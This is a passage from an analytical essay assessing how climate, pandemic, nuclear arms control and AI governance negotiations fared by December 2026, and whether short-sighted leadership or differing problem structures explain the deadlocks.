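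A dispute over the timing of three reports from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, also reached COP31. The reports, now in preparation, will cover the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it. Governments disagree about whether all three should come out in time for the 2028 "global stocktake" of their progress under the Paris Agreement.

Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want the IPCC to publish its reports on a faster schedule. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that scientists need longer to do careful work and fill gaps in the research, and that a slower schedule would let more countries take part. Saudi Arabia defended its position during COP31, as *Saudi Arabia defends stance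 on climate reports amid COP31 fight* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports.

Diana Acconcia, a senior EU climate official, said that some countries were trying to undermine the science because they did not want to do what it called for. Several negotiators told AFP that some governments feared new findings would expose how little they had done (Canadian Affairs, *Fight over climate science intensifies at COP31*, 2026). *Former Climate Diplomats Blame Three Nations for Research Funding Stalemate* (Berwyn, 2026) identifies the three nations as Russia, Saudi Arabia and India.

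The possible schedules differ less than this argument suggests. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four that remained in October 2026. Two would deliver all three reports by September or October 2028, one by February 2029, and one by July 2029. The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and even the fastest schedule would deliver only the first report by then. The other two reports could still reach ministers before that year's COP. A delay until 2029 would leave those ministers without the latest evidence on how to cut emissions, probably the most politically awkward of the three subjects.

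The October session in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row at which governments failed to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment report. On 4 December, weeks before the existing budget ran out, they approved one for 2027 and put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The budget lets the scientists continue, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the work on physical science, said they would do so "under very difficult conditions" (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

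### Pandemics: a treaty waiting for its annex

Of the four requests, the pandemic treaty is the closest to a finished legal agreement. According to WHO, its members adopted the text on 20 May 2025 and gave themselves a year to write the annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. They missed that deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly extended the talks until May 2027.

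One dispute is over how strictly to bind the companies that use the pathogens. By December 2025, more than 80 countries, mostly from Africa and a cross-regional "Group for Equity", had submitted draft contracts (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). They wanted enforceable obligations from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that strict contracts would burden small companies and slow early research, and might drive researchers to get data elsewhere.

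The delay helped the countries that wanted contracts. When the Assembly extended the talks, it told negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts", which makes a purely voluntary system much less likely. In July the EU presented a rival to the African governments' federated model. Both models include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and would give each sample a permanent identifier, so that people could trace the sample and its genetic sequence. They still differ over control of the data and the timing of benefits.

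The Assembly could have held a special session to adopt the annex as early as the end of 2026, though negotiators told Buder this was unlikely. One of the treaty's architects warned against delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). But Ramakrishnan reports that delegates at that month's talks saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. After two more weeks of talks in November, governments repeated that they would finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

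Even if they do, the treaty will need 60 ratifications, so a new pandemic could easily start before the rules that governments wrote in response to the last one take effect.

This negotiation has been slow, but it looks quite different from the collapse at COP31 in Antalya, where several governments did not want the pact to address the main subject at all. Here both sides want a system, and their proposals have a good deal in common.

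### Nuclear weapons: an expired treaty and a failed review

The letter's signatories asked governments to relaunch arms control talks. Instead, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without negotiations on a replacement. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two countries worked on a replacement, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association. Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

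New START's expiry in 2026 is some of the better evidence that individual leaders matter. The treaty had also been about to expire in February 2021, when Joe Biden, only two weeks into his presidency, agreed with Putin to extend it for five years. The treaty was the same in 2026, but the United States had a different president, who could have preserved the limits for a time simply by accepting Putin's offer.

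But other things had changed too. The treaty allowed only one extension, so in 2026 the two presidents could have made only an informal promise. Russia had invaded Ukraine and stopped allowing inspections, which would have made such a promise harder to check. China's arsenal had also grown considerably. A more far-sighted American president might still have accepted the offer, but would have gained less from it than Biden did from the extension in 2021.

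Governments kept talking quietly. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that officials from the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York that October, although none has said publicly what they discussed. American officials also told the Wall Street Journal that they had been holding talks with China about its growing arsenal. In November the Shenzhen declaration promised three-way dialogue on nuclear risks.

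Washington has sent mixed signals about nuclear tests. The 1996 test ban treaty prohibits any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, however small. The United States accuses China of breaking this rule in June 2020 with a 10-ton explosion, less than a thousandth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Such a small test is hard to detect, so in May 2026 the United States joined France and Britain in proposing talks on better monitoring. In October, however, the US mission to the UN announced an event on testing with the claim that the world had been "hoodwinked" into believing in a norm against it. Several diplomats called the American presentation there "confrontational".

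Members of the wider Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York for their five-yearly review in April and May 2026 and, for the third time in a row, failed to agree on a final document. Goodman (2026) writes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conference deadlocked over Iran, just as the 2015 and 2022 reviews had each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada would not accept the terms proposed for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected the text because of its wording on a Ukrainian nuclear power station that Russian troops had occupied.

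Andrei Belousov, who led Russia's delegation in 2026, blamed the actions of Israel and the United States, as well as political disputes, in an interview with Chernenko (2026), *«Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия»*. Israel has never joined the treaty, so it could not have vetoed the document. A war or dispute outside the conference can evidently do as much damage as a delegate's veto.

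Goodman concludes that review conferences cannot ignore regional issues but should not focus on them. This would be sensible if Iran were the only obstacle, but it may not have been. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, preventing the spread of weapons, and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which are the treaty's three main subjects. Even if the parties had agreed on Iran, they might then have disagreed about one of these.

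### AI: new forums and voluntary promises

On AI, UN members did roughly what the letter asked by creating a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, but governments need not produce even "common understandings" until the second meeting, in May 2027.

In November 2026 António Guterres called for a "globally inclusive framework" for managing AI's risks within a year, according to Euronews. The UN's recent record suggests this will be difficult. Governments took eleven months to settle how the panel and the Dialogue would work after agreeing to create them, even though neither body can make rules.

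Some of the more specific promises came from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The accord has deadlines, which many international statements on AI lack, but it is between the US government and US companies and gives other countries no say.

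Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to warn one another about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta, which had both accepted the American commitments.

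American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima. Trump and Xi reached their own understanding on military AI two years after that. This continuity is encouraging, since Trump discarded so much else of Biden's diplomacy. But the statement and the understanding are principles about how armed forces use AI, and they place no limit on the systems that companies are building.

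### Did the same governments block everything?

| Request in 2024 | Result by December 2026 | Main blockers | Form of any progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on clean-energy finance | A goal of $300 billion a year for climate finance; no pact at COP31 | Saudi Arabia and Russia on fossil fuels; rich countries on adaptation money; the EU, Britain and others on the final text | A UN finance goal, then voluntary coalitions |
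| Conclude an equitable pandemic treaty | Adopted in May 2025 but not in force; annex a year late | No single blocker; the EU and other rich countries disagree with African governments and their allies about contracts | A treaty open to all WHO members |
| Relaunch nuclear arms talks | New START expired; third failed treaty review in a row | The United States on keeping the old limits; China on joining talks; disputes over Iran | Private consultations and a promised three-way dialogue |
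| Start to build global AI governance | A UN panel and Dialogue without power to make rules | The United States on global governance | UN forums, voluntary promises by companies, and statements by leaders |

The United States comes closest to fitting the leadership explanation. Under Trump it has left WHO, begun to leave the climate convention, let New START lapse and rejected global governance of AI. A different president might well have chosen differently in each case.

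But the United States did not cause all the deadlocks. It had been out of WHO for four months when the remaining members missed their deadline for the pandemic agreement's annex, and the main dispute was between African and European governments. The argument about the IPCC's timetable began in January 2024, when Biden was president, and many of the disagreements over fossil fuels also began during his term. The Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews failed under Obama, Biden and Trump.

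Other governments change sides from one subject to another. Russia opposed wording on fossil fuels but offered to keep the limits on its own warheads. China wanted a slower timetable for climate science and has long resisted arms control. But it supports a central role for the UN in AI and belongs to the Group for Equity, which wants firmer rules on sharing vaccines. The EU demanded the strongest language on fossil fuels but resisted early obligations on companies that develop vaccines. Saudi Arabia was very important at COP31 but hardly matters to the other three negotiations.

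Most of these positions are easy to predict from what each country stands to lose. Oil exporters resist limits on oil, countries with large drug companies worry about those companies' contracts, and the country with the leading AI industry opposes global authority over AI. This fits the view that the problems have different structures.

The Elders could reply that short-sighted leadership is still the common cause, and that it appears wherever each country has the most to lose. That may be true, but the explanation then loses its clearest prediction. If any government's refusal on any subject counts as weak leadership, the explanation fits no matter which countries block which negotiations.

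### Did the talks rise and fall together?

The timing supports The Elders in one respect, since three of the four subjects suffered setbacks in 2026. New START ended in February, the nuclear review failed in the same week of May that WHO's members postponed their annex, and the climate pact collapsed six months later.

Results were much more mixed in 2025. Governments adopted the pandemic treaty in May and set up the UN's AI bodies in August, then kept the fossil-fuel roadmap out of the COP30 decision in November. The two failures in May 2026 had largely unrelated causes. Delegates in New York were divided over Iran, while those in Geneva argued about laboratory samples and contracts.

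Several bad results in one year are also less surprising than they seem. If four unrelated negotiations each had an even chance of going badly in a given year, at least three would go badly in about 31% of years by chance (five of the 16 equally likely combinations of results).

Decision rules may explain some of the differences. COP31 and the nuclear review both depended on consensus in practice, and both ended without their main document. The World Health Assembly, which can vote, adopted the pandemic treaty, and the UN General Assembly, which can also vote, set up the AI bodies. The possibility of a vote may have discouraged a few governments from holding out. But the pandemic treaty's annex still missed its deadline, and the AI bodies were easier to accept because they had so little power.

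"Start to build" is a much easier request to satisfy than "conclude" or "relaunch", so AI's better result does not mean that governments handled AI better than the other issues. By a harder standard, such as enforceable limits on frontier AI, the result would look at least as poor as the nuclear one.

### What would count as a fair test?

The letter's signatories chose these four subjects partly because they thought governments were neglecting them. Governments' later struggles with all four are therefore weak evidence of a general failure of leadership, because the signatories were less likely to choose subjects that governments were handling well.

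A fairer test would also include subjects that were not on the list. A World Trade Organization agreement against harmful fishing subsidies took effect in September 2025, and a treaty protecting life in the high seas followed in January 2026. Talks on a plastics treaty broke down in August 2025, with oil producers among those opposing limits on plastic production. Governments had much the same leaders throughout this period, so leadership alone cannot easily explain why some agreements moved forward and others did not. The plastics talks do suggest that countries defend the same industries in different negotiations.

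Three hand-picked examples do not settle whether leaders have become more short-sighted either. Governments finished writing the fishing and high seas agreements before 2024, when some countries had different leaders, and ratifying a text is often easier than negotiating one. The four main negotiations also overlapped with the wars in Ukraine and Iran and with Trump's return to office, which could have damaged several of them at once whether or not leaders in general had become more short-sighted.

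Researchers could learn more by comparing many negotiations before and after a change of leader, as with New START in 2021 and 2026. They would need to rate each leader's long-term commitment from earlier speeches, budgets and votes, without knowing how the talks turned out. Otherwise they might rate a leader's commitment as weak just because the talks failed.
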